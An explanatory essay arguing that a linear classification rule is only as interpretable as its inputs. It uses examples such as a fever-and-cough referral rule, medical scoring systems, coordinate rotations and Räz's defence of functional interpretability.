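# Why a linear rule is only as readable as its inputs

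## Linear threshold units and what it means to read one

A linear threshold unit is a rule that turns a list of numbers into a yes or a no. It multiplies each number in the list by a fixed number called a weight, adds up the results, and fires (answers yes) if the total passes a threshold. With inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, the unit fires when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b > 0

or, in the usual shorthand, when w·x + b > 0. The extra number b, the bias, is just the threshold with its sign flipped: asking for a total above 2.5 is the same as subtracting 2.5 and asking for a total above 0.

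This mechanism is so simple that people often hold up linear rules as models anyone can understand, and neural networks as models nobody can. Lipton (2016) questioned both claims in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. A weight measures how much an input counts, which is useful mainly to someone who knows what the input is. A doctor can agree or disagree with a weight of 4 on "has high blood pressure", but has no basis for judging the same weight on the 211th number in an unlabelled list, even though the arithmetic is identical.

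A linear rule may be only as readable as its inputs. "Readable" here means that a person can tell from the weights and inputs which cases the rule accepts and how changing an input changes the decision.

### Where the unit turns up

The same form goes by several names, including "neuron" in neural networks. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Neural Networks*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, trace the word "neural" to the McCulloch-Pitts neuron of 1943, a simplified model of a brain cell as a computing element. An artificial neuron computes w·x + b and passes the result through an activation function. If that function is a step, which outputs 1 when the result is above zero and 0 otherwise, the neuron is exactly a linear threshold unit. Modern networks mostly use smoother functions, so a neuron's output varies by degrees, but the weighted sum is the same.

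Statisticians know the form as logistic regression, which computes z = w·x + b and converts z to a probability with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The output is yes when the probability is above 0.5. The sigmoid equals 0.5 exactly when z is 0, so the output is yes when w·x + b is above 0.

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, work through a rule of this kind that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. It has six inputs, and for their sample review the sum runs as follows:

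| Input | Value | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of positive words | 3 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Number of negative words | 2 | −5.0 | −10.0 |
| The word "no" appears | 1 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Number of pronouns like "I" and "you" | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| An exclamation mark appears | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Logarithm of the review's length | 4.19 | 0.7 | 2.93 |

With a bias of 0.1, the total is 0.83, which the sigmoid turns into a 70% probability that the review is positive. This prediction is fragile because replacing one neutral word with a negative one lowers the total by 5, to about −4.2, which changes the prediction to negative.

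A linear probe has the same form, but its inputs come from inside a neural network. Researchers run the network on many examples, record some of the numbers it computes along the way, and train a linear rule on those numbers to detect a chosen property, such as whether a word is a noun.

The points-based scores that doctors use also become linear threshold units when a cutoff is added, with the points as the weights. Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems*, cite CHADS₂, a score for stroke risk in people with an irregular heartbeat. It gives 1 point each for recent heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and 2 points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. Such scores are much older than machine learning. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, traces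 them back at least to the criminologist Burgess's 1928 model of parole violation, and counts hundreds in medicine today. *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Interpretable Classification* (2013) also mentions uses in assessing the safety of military vessels and rating business schools.

These scores are the standard example of a readable linear rule, and their designers work to keep them readable. Ustun and Rudin (2014), in *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification*, name some of the qualities that help. A score should have few inputs, because people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. Small whole-number weights make inputs easy to compare. The signs of the weights should agree with what experts already believe, so that a known risk factor never lowers the predicted risk. An even simpler version sets every weight to 1, and the rule becomes "say yes if at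 least M of these N things are true", so the reader only has to count.

Ustun and Rudin built one such score with the sleep laboratory at Massachusetts General Hospital, to screen patients for obstructive sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing stops and starts during sleep. They had 1,922 patient records with 33 yes-or-no inputs, and the doctors would accept at most five inputs in the final rule. An optimisation program chose these:

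| Input | Points |
|---|---|
| Age 60 or over | 4 |
| High blood pressure | 4 |
| Body mass index 30 or over | 2 |
| Body mass index 40 or over | 2 more |
| Female | −6 |

The rule predicts sleep apnoea if the total is above 1. In testing, it detected 61.4% of true cases and wrongly flagged 20.9% of patients without the disorder. A much more complicated model using all 33 inputs detected 64.3% at about the same rate of false alarms, so on this problem the readable rule was only slightly less accurate.

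### A rule for fever and cough

A small invented example makes it easier to separate the weights from the names. Suppose a clinic gives a patient 2 points for a fever and 1 point for a cough, and refers the patient to a doctor if the total exceeds 2.5. Each input is 1 if the symptom is present and 0 if absent, so there are four possible cases.

| Fever | Cough | Total | Refer? |
|---|---|---|---|
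| No | No | 0 | No |
| No | Yes | 1 | No |
| Yes | No | 2 | No |
| Yes | Yes | 3 | Yes |

The clinic refers only patients who have both symptoms. The two symptoms therefore matter equally to the decision, even though fever has twice the weight of cough. The clinic could give 1 point for each, set the threshold at 1.5, and refer exactly the same people. Even in a rule this small, the weights have to be read together with the threshold to see how much each symptom matters.

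Now erase the names. The rule becomes: fire if 2x₁ + x₂ > 2.5.

A reader who knows only that x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1 can still fill in the table and see that the rule fires only when both are 1. But they can no longer describe a patient the clinic would refer, or judge whether the rule is a good one. A nurse could argue about whether referring people who have both a fever and a cough is cautious enough, but not without knowing that x₁ and x₂ stand for those symptoms.

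There is a less obvious loss too. The name "fever", as the clinic uses it, came with the information that the input is either 0 or 1. If x₁ could be 1.3, it would contribute 2.6 points and the rule would fire with no help from x₂ at all. Knowing what an input stands for includes knowing what values it can take, and without that the table itself is a guess. (Rewriting the rule in other coordinates can make matters worse still, by mixing the two symptoms together.)

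### What a reader can do with a readable rule

The most basic part of reading a linear rule is predicting its output. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested how well people could do this in experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear model that outputs a price directly and so has no threshold. They all saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices, but the model had either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. Those who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing what it would predict. Seeing the weights helped much less with eight inputs, although each input was an ordinary fact about an apartment.

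A reader can also work out what would change the answer. For example, Lipton notes that the American credit-scoring company FICO trains its models with logistic regression, citing interpretability as a reason. The inputs include a borrower's debt ratio and number of late payments. A borrower who knows this can improve their debt ratio by getting a higher credit limit and spending the same amount. This helps the borrower but may hurt the lender, since the borrower is no more likely to repay.

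Labelled inputs also make mistakes easier to spot. Lipton retells a case from Caruana and colleagues, whose model of death from pneumonia rated patients as safer if they also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively and so fewer of them died. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withheld the treatment that kept those patients alive. Anyone with a little medical knowledge can see that something is wrong, but only if the input is labelled "asthma" rather than "x₁₇".

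The sleep apnoea score is a smaller example that a reader can check by hand. Ustun and Rudin report a version of the rule that their medical collaborators put into words. For women, it predicts apnoea only if body mass index is at least 40 and the patient is also either 60 or over or has high blood pressure. A woman of 65 with high blood pressure and a body mass index of 25 scores 4 + 4 − 6 = 2, which is above 1, so the score flags her but the version in words leaves her out. This mismatch is not a flaw in the score, but it shows how easily a description of a rule can differ from the rule, and how quickly a reader can catch the error when the inputs have names.

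People may not catch a model's mistake even when they have the information to do so. In the apartment experiments, the model added $350,000 for each bathroom and so badly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who could not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail was overwhelming them, and in a later experiment they added a note that the apartment was unusual. The gap essentially disappeared. The problem seems to have been attention more than meaning, since participants understood what the inputs meant.

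Finally, a person affected by the decision can contest it. Lipton argues that an explanation helps with this only if it rests on claims that could turn out to be false, and if the decision can change when they do. "This patient has a fever" is a claim that can be checked with a thermometer. The patient can't dispute "x₁ is 1" without knowing what x₁ stands for. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 factors, and if the staff who enter them make a typing error 1% of the time, more than half of all surveys will contain at least one error. A defendant can find such an error only by seeing which facts were entered. A judge who could see the inputs would also learn that they don't include the seriousness of the current crime.

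### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

Some of the disagreement about linear rules comes from people using "interpretable" to mean different things. Lipton distinguishes three ways a model can be transparent.

*Simulatability* is a property of the whole model. A model is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and weights and, in a reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. What counts as reasonable is a matter of judgement, but a linear rule with ten thousand inputs is too large, and a small enough neural network might be easier to simulate.

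*Decomposability* requires an intuitive explanation for every input, every parameter (here, the weights and the bias) and every calculation. Lipton points out that the inputs must therefore be individually interpretable, which rules out some models with anonymous or heavily engineered inputs.

*Algorithmic transparency* is about the learning procedure that produced the weights. Lipton points out that for linear models, mathematicians understand the shape of the error that training reduces and can prove that training will settle on a unique solution. They have no comparable guarantee for deep networks.

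The nameless rule, 2x₁ + x₂ > 2.5, does well on two of these three definitions. A child could simulate it. If a standard procedure had learned its weights from data, the proofs about that procedure would hold whether the inputs were symptoms or share prices. The rule fails only on decomposability, the only definition that explicitly requires inputs a person can understand. The test Lipton describes for simulatability is about carrying out the calculation, which a person can do without knowing what it is for. Lipton's introductory description of simulatability, the ability to "contemplate the entire model at once", could be read as requiring understandable inputs too, since it is hard to contemplate x₁, but the test itself does not require them.

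This partly explains why two people can disagree about whether the same linear rule is interpretable. One is thinking of the arithmetic or the training, and the other wants to know what the numbers stand for.

### Pixels, token embeddings and hidden activations

Outside medicine and credit, many linear rules receive inputs that nobody has named.

A computer stores each pixel, or dot, of a colour image as three numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A photograph 200 pixels wide and 200 high is therefore a list of 120,000 numbers. A person knows that each number measures light at one spot, but people rarely reason about single spots when they decide whether a picture shows a cat.

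A language model receives text as token embeddings. The model's software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers, often thousands of them. Training sets these numbers. Nobody chose the 40th to stand for politeness or the past tense, and there may be no ordinary word for what it does stand for.

Hidden activations are the numbers a neural network computes between its input and its output. Jurafsky and Martin describe a network as a series of logistic regressions stacked on top of each other. In this picture, a hidden activation is the output of one unit and an input to the units above it. A unit high in the stack may have a simple formula, but each of its inputs is the result of another formula, whose own inputs came from further down.

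In older language software, a person wrote each input by hand. To decide whether a full stop ends a sentence, for instance, a programmer might supply the input "the word before it is in our list of abbreviations". Jurafsky and Martin explain that designing inputs this way takes a great deal of human effort, so recent systems learn them from data instead. The programmer knew what a hand-written input meant before writing it, but anyone who wants to read a rule built on learned inputs has to work out their meaning afterwards.

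## The argument that a rule is only as readable as its inputs

The argument has three premises:

1. To read a weight is to say how its input affects the decision.
2. Such a statement informs only a reader who knows what the input stands for.
3. Some inputs stand for nothing the reader can identify.

It follows that nobody can read a rule over such inputs weight by weight.

The argument only sets an upper limit on how readable a rule can be. Someone might still learn a lot about an unreadable rule by running it on a thousand cases and looking at which ones it accepts, but they would be studying its behaviour rather than reading its weights. Named inputs also don't guarantee a readable rule, since there can be too many of them to take in.

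### Reading a weight

Readers usually interpret a weight as the change in the total when its input rises by one unit and every other input stays fixed. *Some models are useful, but how do we know which ones?* (2022) describes this meaning as clear to anyone who knows a little statistics, provided that the measurement scales make sense. It is discussing linear regression, which outputs the total itself and has no threshold. A weight of 1.8 per degree Celsius and a weight of 1 per degree Fahrenheit describe the same effect, so a reader who doesn't know the unit can't tell whether a weight is large.

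A threshold makes it harder to read an input's effect on the decision from its weight. In the clinic's rule for fever and cough, a cough changes the decision only for a patient with a fever. The first premise therefore needs a small correction, because a weight describes how its input affects the total. The reader has to compare the total with the threshold to work out the decision. The argument still holds, and if anything the reader needs to know more about the inputs, because the effect of one on the decision depends on the values of the others.

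More seriously, weights may not mean what people take them to mean. *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (2026) describes regressions on two physics datasets, one about superconductivity and one about glassy materials. The models predicted well, but their weights swung sharply up and down from one input to the next. Ridge regression, a common remedy that penalises large weights, reduced these swings. But the pattern of weights could then change drastically with the strength of the penalty, even when the accuracy barely changed.

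We can't learn from these weights which properties of a material matter. But the premise is only that each weight correctly describes how its input affects that particular model's prediction, and this is still true here.

### Knowing what the input stands for

The second premise has a close parallel in computer programming. Olah's informal 2022 note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, explains what it takes to understand a trained neural network by comparing it to a compiled program, which a computer can run but people can't easily read. The network's weights are like the program's instructions, and its activations are like the program's variables. Olah writes that a line such as "y = x + 5" is meaningless to someone who doesn't know what x and y are.

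"Meaningless" is a bit strong, since the reader knows that y is five more than x. But they can't tell whether the line adds five days to a deadline or five pounds to a bill, so they can't say what the program is for or whether the line is a mistake.

People who reverse-engineer software face this problem all the time, because compiled programs generally don't come with variable names. They have to work out what each variable represents, and before that they have to decide which stretches of memory make up one variable. Olah thinks the same is true of networks: to understand a weight, one has to understand the activations on both sides of it. (Olah also remarks that variables get their meaning from how the rest of the program uses them, which suggests one way to find out what an unnamed input stands for.)

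Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, reach a similar view from mathematics. They draw models as diagrams of boxes and wires, and point out that a diagram can be explicit while its parts mean nothing to the reader, so any interpretation has to be added to the structure. They divide an interpretation into two parts. The first attaches a concept to a variable, such as "brightness", and the second attaches meanings to the variable's values, such as 0 for dark and 1 for bright. A reader of the clinic's rule needs both, because "fever" doesn't help much if they don't know whether 1 means the patient has a fever.

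Some evidence also comes from people who use linear models at work. In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) conclude from projects in five fields that models are "only as interpretable as their features". In one project, they worked with staff who decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. A linear model with more than 400 inputs gave each case a risk score from 1 to 20, and the researchers showed the staff how much each input had contributed. Most of the staff's confusion and distrust came from the inputs rather than the model or the type of explanation. One input read "role of child is sibling is FALSE", and others, such as whether the family received food aid, seemed unrelated to abuse.

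This supports the premise, but it doesn't show how much the wording mattered, because the researchers don't report giving staff the same model with better-worded inputs. People had chosen all of these inputs by hand and described them in ordinary language, so the case also suggests that an input needs more than a name to be readable.

### Inputs nobody can identify

Many writers accept that inputs matter but do not expect uninterpretable inputs to be a lasting obstacle. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) notes that the interpretability of a linear model depends on both its size and how meaningful its inputs are. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) makes interpretable inputs a main requirement for an interpretable model, but assumes that somebody can always supply them. If that were true, the third premise would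 describe only a temporary inconvenience.

Researchers still publish rules whose inputs they cannot name. In *From Embeddings to Equations*, Khorshidi, Yazdanjue and colleagues (2025) used existing networks, without changing them, to turn each text or image into a list of roughly a thousand numbers. They then searched for formulas that could classify the text or image from those numbers alone. For handwritten digits, the formulas used only 17 of the 1,024 numbers, with a median of four per digit. Their F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.99 out of 1.

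The most influential inputs affect the predicted probability much as they would in a linear rule, although the formulas include multiplication and division and so aren't linear rules. The probability rises almost in a straight line as the input called d618 rises, and it falls as d303 rises.

Khorshidi and colleagues call these formulas "human-readable". A person can read them the way they can read "y = x + 5", and a formula with four inputs is shorter than the sleep apnoea score, which has five. But a reader can't tell from the formula whether a digit with a high d618 has a loop, leans to the left or was written with a thick pen.

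A formula's purpose is also little help in guessing what its inputs mean. With the same text network, d687 and d112 were the two most influential numbers both for sorting sentences into positive and negative and for sorting newsgroup posts by topic. Their influence in the second task makes it harder to infer from the first that they measure how favourable a sentence is. Khorshidi and colleagues acknowledge that linking such numbers back to words or parts of an image would take further work.

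Whether a reader can identify an input depends on who the reader is and what people have found out so far. If somebody discovers next year what d618 measures, the formula would become much easier to read without any change to its weights, as the second premise implies.

### The same rule in other coordinates

Anyone can replace a linear rule's list of inputs with a different one and adjust the weights so that every decision stays the same. The discussion so far has assumed a fixed list that a reader either understands or doesn't.

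Suppose that the rule receives a new list x′ = Ax in place of x. Here A is a matrix, a table of numbers that specifies how much of each old coordinate goes into each new one. Suppose also that A is invertible, so the old list can be worked out from the new one and no information is lost. The new weights w′ must give the same total as the old ones in every case:

w′·(Ax) = w·x for every x

The left side equals (Aᵀw′)·x, where Aᵀ, the transpose of A, is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. The two sides can agree for every x only if Aᵀw′ = w. Therefore

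w′ = (Aᵀ)⁻¹w

The threshold stays where it was. Since every case gets the same total as before, every case gets the same decision.

Now apply this to the clinic. Write f for fever and c for cough, so that the rule is 2f + c > 2.5. Suppose that the clinic's software stores neither symptom, but stores these two mixtures of them:

u = 0.6f + 0.8c

v = −0.8f + 0.6c

This change is a rotation, which turns the axes without stretching anything. For a rotation, (Aᵀ)⁻¹ is just A, so the new weights come from mixing the old weights, 2 and 1, in the same proportions:

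weight on u = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2

weight on v = −0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = −1

The rule is now: refer the patient if 2u − v > 2.5.

| Fever | Cough | u | v | 2f + c | 2u − v | Refer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| No | Yes | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Yes | No | 0.6 | −0.8 | 2 | 2 | No |
| Yes | Yes | 1.4 | −0.2 | 3 | 3 | Yes |

Every total and every decision is the same, but the second weight has gone from 1 to −1. A reader who took u and v for two symptoms would conclude that the second symptom counts against seeing a doctor, although none of the clinic's symptoms does.

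The minus sign is correct, because raising v while keeping u fixed lowers the total. But to raise v by 1 in this way, a patient would have to lose 0.8 of a fever and gain 0.6 of a cough. No two of the four possible patients in the table have the same u or the same v. Any two patients therefore differ in both coordinates, so the usual reading of a weight ("raise this input and keep the others fixed") describes a comparison that never occurs.

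Even the length of a rule depends on the coordinates. Let the coordinates be s = 2f + c and c. The formula for w′ now gives weights of 1 and 0, so the rule is s > 2.5. A rule can't have fewer inputs than this, but someone who doesn't know how the clinic calculates s can't tell from it who gets referred, because f, c and their weights now appear only in the definition of s.

Training won't reliably find the readable version either. *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?* (2026) includes the algebra for least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear model. An invertible change of coordinates doesn't alter how much each past case influences a new prediction, so the predictions stay the same. Ridge regression can give different predictions in different coordinates, but not if the change is a rotation. A clinic that fitted its model to u and v by either method would get the same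 predictions as it would from fever and cough. Its accuracy would therefore be the same, even though a nurse could read only the model that uses fever and cough.

Engineers can rewrite real language models in a similar way, by rotating the numbers inside the model and adjusting the neighbouring weights so that the outputs stay the same. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, proposes that a measurement describes what a model computes only if it stays the same under every such rewriting. Karasan applied this test to a statistical method for counting how many directions in a model's internal numbers carry real structure. In one control experiment, rewriting changed the count for 1,141 of 1,200 texts. Across five models, rewriting reversed a median of 26% of the yes-or-no judgements based on the method. Repeating the method with fresh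 random numbers, but without rewriting the model, reversed none of 1,200 judgements.

A single weight fails Karasan's test, since even its sign can change. Readability therefore depends on the coordinates in which a rule is written, not just on the function. The clinic's two rules refer the same patients, but a nurse can read only the one about fever and cough.

A reader who knows how u and v were mixed can substitute the two mixtures into 2u − v and recover 2f + c. Olah notes that this kind of substitution works for some special networks, where one can describe every operation in terms of the model's inputs and outputs. In most networks it fails, because the hidden activations aren't simple weighted sums of the inputs.

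### Räz's objection

Many people call linear models interpretable without asking about the inputs. *Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates* (2023), which disputes this view, lists their usual reasons: the model's structure is simple, the structure and output are easy to understand, each weight gives the average change in the prediction per unit of its input, and inputs with larger weights have more effect. A person could accept all of these reasons for a rule over x₁ to x₅₀ without knowing what any of the inputs were.

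The philosopher Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, develops this view much more carefully. He studies what he calls functional interpretability, which is how well people understand the function that a trained model computes. He sets aside how training produced the function and whether it describes the world accurately. Understanding a function means grasping it, which comes in degrees. People show their grasp through what they can do, such as saying how the output would change if an input changed, or roughly anticipating the function's behavior without calculating anything.

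Räz gives four reasons why linear functions do well by this standard:

- The function has a simple shape, a flat surface, which people can draw when there are only one or two inputs.
- Each weight is the strength with which its input counts in the calculation.
- The contributions of the inputs add up, with no interactions between them.
- The same change in an input produces the same change in the output everywhere.

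The last property is unique to linear functions. An earlier version of the paper, Räz's *ML Interpretability* (2022), says this property allows "local-to-global inference", because anyone who knows how a linear function behaves at one point knows how it behaves everywhere. Decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, don't allow this, because a tree's behaviour in one region doesn't show how it behaves in another.

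If Räz is right, the second premise is false, because a reader who has no idea what x₁ is can still learn about the function from a statement about how x₁ affects the total.

Lipton argued that linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to match the accuracy of deep networks, which makes the linear models harder to interpret. He also pointed out that an input's weight can depend on which other inputs the model has. For example, vaccination may seem to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity. Räz replies that these problems are real, but he classes them as problems of understanding something about the world *with* a model rather than understanding the model itself.

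Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) make a similar distinction in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*. They use "interpretability" for understanding a model's structure, which they say has nothing to do with knowledge of the subject. For example, Newton's law of gravity would be just as interpretable if the gravitational constant had a different value. They use "explainability" for connecting the model to what scientists already know. By these definitions, a rule over unnamed numbers can be interpretable without being explainable.

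This makes the dispute look partly verbal, and I think it partly is.

But Gambhir and colleagues treat explainability as necessary. Without it, they write, a supposed discovery is "just a contextless list of numbers, fits, and measurements".

There is also a substantive disagreement about what makes linear models easy to understand. In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) give three reasons. Two match Räz's, namely that each weight gives a positive or negative contribution and that the contributions add up without getting mixed together. Räz's list omits the reason they put first, which is that the inputs are clearly anchored in observations, such as measurements.

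### What a reader can learn from form alone

Räz is right that a rule's form is informative. A reader who knows only that the inputs to the nameless rule 2x₁ + x₂ > 2.5 are numbers can calculate individual decisions, but can also tell that raising either input will never turn a yes into a no, and that one unit of x₁ makes up for two units of x₂. If a case totals 2.1, they know that raising x₂ by more than 0.4 will get it accepted. They also know that if the rule accepts two cases, it accepts every case on the straight line between them.

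People can rarely establish such things by looking at the weights of a large neural network. For some jobs, such as checking that software calculates the rule correctly, a reader needs only the rule itself.

But some of what Räz says about linear functions is true of the total and not of the decision. His examples all have continuous inputs and outputs, and in the 2022 version he says that classification and discrete inputs still need work. A linear threshold unit is a classifier, and the same change in an input can alter its decision in one case but not in another. Someone who saw that a cough makes no difference to the decision when a patient has no fever, and inferred that coughs never matter, would be wrong. They could avoid the mistake by reasoning about the total, but to get from the total to the decision they need to know which totals can occur. That depends on which values the inputs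 can take, which a reader of a nameless rule doesn't know.

When a change of coordinates turns the clinic's rule into 2u − v > 2.5, the total is still a flat surface, the contributions still add up, and the slope is still the same everywhere. These three properties hold after any change of coordinates by an invertible matrix, including those that produce inputs nobody can read. So they can't explain why a nurse can read one version and not the other. The only property on Räz's list that changes is the strength of each input, which is what a person relies on when reading a rule weight by weight.

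Räz could reply that a function's inputs are part of its definition, so 2f + c and 2u − v are two different functions, and both are easy to grasp. That definition is reasonable, but it means that a person could fully grasp 2u − v without being able to describe a single patient whom the clinic would refer.

A function's form can also depend on which inputs the reader has. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) illustrates this with small networks built by Tracr, a compiler that turns a known program into a network, so researchers know in advance what it computes. One program detects the letter A followed by the letter B. If an earlier part of the network has already combined the two letters into a coordinate that records "AB detected", an additive model can use it directly. If the only coordinates available are "the previous letter is A" and "the current letter is B", an additive model accounts for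 only about half of the variation in the detector, because the detector responds to the combination. This differs from the clinic's change of coordinates because the smaller set leaves out the finished detector.

Räz's distinction between understanding a model and understanding the world with it works well for the flu example, since whether vaccination lowers the risk is a question about the world. But knowing that x₁ stands for fever is not the same as knowing that the rule is accurate. A nurse could read the clinic's rule even if it referred entirely the wrong people, and might discover the error by reading it.

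A model can also become more accurate while becoming harder to read. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) describes a hypothetical researcher, Laura, who predicts students' maths grades. When she replaces a linear model that has one input with a three-layer neural network that uses all the available inputs, her average squared error falls from 16.0 to 8.9, but it is no longer clear what the model's parameters correspond to. What the parts of a model stand for is therefore a separate question from how well the model fits the world. Räz has good reason to set aside fit when he asks how well people understand a model, but that doesn't justify setting aside what its parts stand for.

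One of Räz's own reasons for caring about functional interpretability supports this argument. He says that people affected by a prediction must know what it is before they can challenge it, and he accepts that grasping the function is not enough for full understanding. Räz's later chapter *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (2024) proposes distinguishing kinds of interpretability by what we want to explain as well as by what we use to explain it. The weights and the threshold are enough to explain why the pair (1, 1) gets a yes, but explaining to a patient why the clinic referred them requires knowing that the first number records a fever and the second a cough.

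## What makes an input meaningful

The hand-written inputs to the child-abuse screening model suggested that a meaningful input needs more than a name. People might want at least four things from one:

- It has a name the reader knows.
- It refers to something in the world that the reader can reason about.
- The reader could recompute it from the raw data.
- The reader can see why it bears on the outcome.

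"Fever" meets all four, so it is easy to treat them as one requirement. Many other inputs meet some and fail the rest.

### A vocabulary for inputs

Zytek and colleagues propose separate terms for the properties that people have in mind when they call an input interpretable. These six matter most here:

| Term | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Readable | Words and codes that the reader knows |
| Human-worded | The wording that is most natural for the reader |
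| Understandable | A real-world quantity that the reader can reason about |
| Meaningful | A reason for the reader to believe that the input is related to the outcome |
| Trackable | A link from each value back to the raw data behind it |
| Simulatable | Enough information for the reader to recompute the value from that data |

Zytek and colleagues call an input "readable" if it only has familiar wording, which is much less than a person needs to read a rule. They use "meaningful" to describe an input's connection to the outcome, whereas most people would call an input meaningful if it stood for something they could identify and reason about. This sense is closer to what Zytek and colleagues call "understandable".

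Some of the properties imply others. A human-worded input is always readable, but "gender is male: TRUE" is readable without being human-worded, because most people would write "gender: male". A simulatable input is always trackable, but a trackable one may not be simulatable. Zytek and colleagues give the example of "test grade over time", which clearly comes from a student's test grades but could be the slope of a trend line through them or the gap between the latest grade and the average. For a student who scored 50, 70 and 60, the slope is 5 points per test and the gap is 0.

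Model developers often want inputs that predict the outcome and come in a format the model accepts. Converting inputs to that format can make them harder to understand, for instance when a developer replaces a height in metres with its distance from the average height.

### Five difficult inputs

The table below applies the four definitions to five inputs, most of them from Zytek and colleagues. The answers assume a reader with no special training.

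| Input | Familiar name? | Something the reader can reason about? | Can the reader recompute it? | Can the reader see why it matters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An anonymous column, x12 | No | No | No | No |
| A principal component, with its formula | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| log(humidity), for predicting rain | Yes | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
| A "quality" score, for predicting a car's top speed | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
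| "Parents' date of birth missing", for predicting risk to a child | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The anonymous column is the easy case, since it fails everything. It may still be an excellent predictor.

A principal component is a weighted sum of the original inputs, with weights chosen so that the first component captures as much of the variation between cases as possible. In a forest dataset that Zytek and colleagues use, the first component is −1.965 for one patch of forest and 2.278 for the next. They count such an input as unreadable unless it comes with an explanation of which inputs went into it. Even with the full formula, a reader could recompute the 2.278 exactly but would still not know what property of the patch it measures.

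Someone can recompute an input without knowing what it means. For example, a nurse could calculate the clinic's mixture u = 0.6f + 0.8c for every patient and have no word for what it measures. Similarly, anyone with a copy of Khorshidi and colleagues' image network can recompute d618, but that alone doesn't tell them what it means.

Zytek and colleagues consider log(humidity) readable but doubt that it is understandable. This seems to depend on how comfortable the reader is with logarithms. Someone who knows that a weight on a logarithm describes the effect of multiplying the input can reason about it well. For example, going from 20% to 40% humidity changes the total as much as going from 40% to 80%. The film-review rule gave a weight of 0.7 to the logarithm of a review's length, so doubling the length adds about 0.49 to the total, whether the review has 50 words or 500.

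The "quality" score has the opposite problem, because everyone thinks they understand it. One reader may take it to mean reliability and another the finish of the paintwork, and neither can check without the formula. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the similar example of a bank that rejects a loan because the applicant's "income" and "character" were too low. Lipton points to a more serious danger. Journalists and social scientists have shown that when colleges explain admissions by virtues such as "leadership" or "originality", these words often disguise racial or gender discrimination.

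Language models can now produce inputs of this kind on request. In one of the tests in *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction* (2026), the most influential input was a language model's score for the spelling and capitalisation of a title. *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026) describes a logistic regression over ten yes-or-no inputs, each defined in plain words, and claims "end-to-end transparency" for it. A reader can inspect the definitions, the answers and the weights. They can't follow how the language model arrived at each answer, but they can answer the same question about the same case and see whether they agree, which they couldn't do with an input labelled only x12.

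The last input comes from the child-abuse project, where one participant noticed that the model treated two missing dates of birth as a sign of lower risk, which, the participant wrote, "I can't imagine is protective". The participant knew what the input was and could have checked the file for the dates, but couldn't see why their absence should matter.

But this participant had read the rule. They knew which fact the model used and whether it raised or lowered the score, and they objected to it, much as a doctor might object to a pneumonia model in which asthma lowers the predicted risk. If people had to see why an input was relevant before they could read a rule, nobody could read a rule and find it absurd.

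This suggests that the second definition is the one that matters for reading a rule. To describe the cases a rule accepts, a person needs inputs that refer to things they can identify and reason about, including the values those things can take. A familiar name helps with this. Being able to recompute an input helps a person check or contest its value, and seeing its relevance helps them decide whether to trust the rule. All of these are worth having, but Zytek and colleagues point out that a model restricted to inputs people already find relevant can't reveal patterns that would surprise them.

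### Evidence from users

Researchers have rarely asked which of these properties help people. Zytek and colleagues searched 19 leading conferences and journals for papers since 2015 that mention machine learning and "interpretable features" or an equivalent phrase. They found 106, compared with 13,104 that mention machine learning and features of any kind. Forty-nine of the 106 claimed to produce interpretable features, but only 30 gave even a brief definition or measure of them. Seven of those 30 defined interpretable features as those that humans chose, or ones similar to them, a standard that every input to the child-abuse model meets.

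Only one of the 106 papers measured the interpretability of features directly with users. In that study, 35 people were given a definition and a formula for each feature and asked to calculate its value on new data. The test is clear, but it covers only the third definition, and someone could pass it on a principal component by working through the formula with a calculator.

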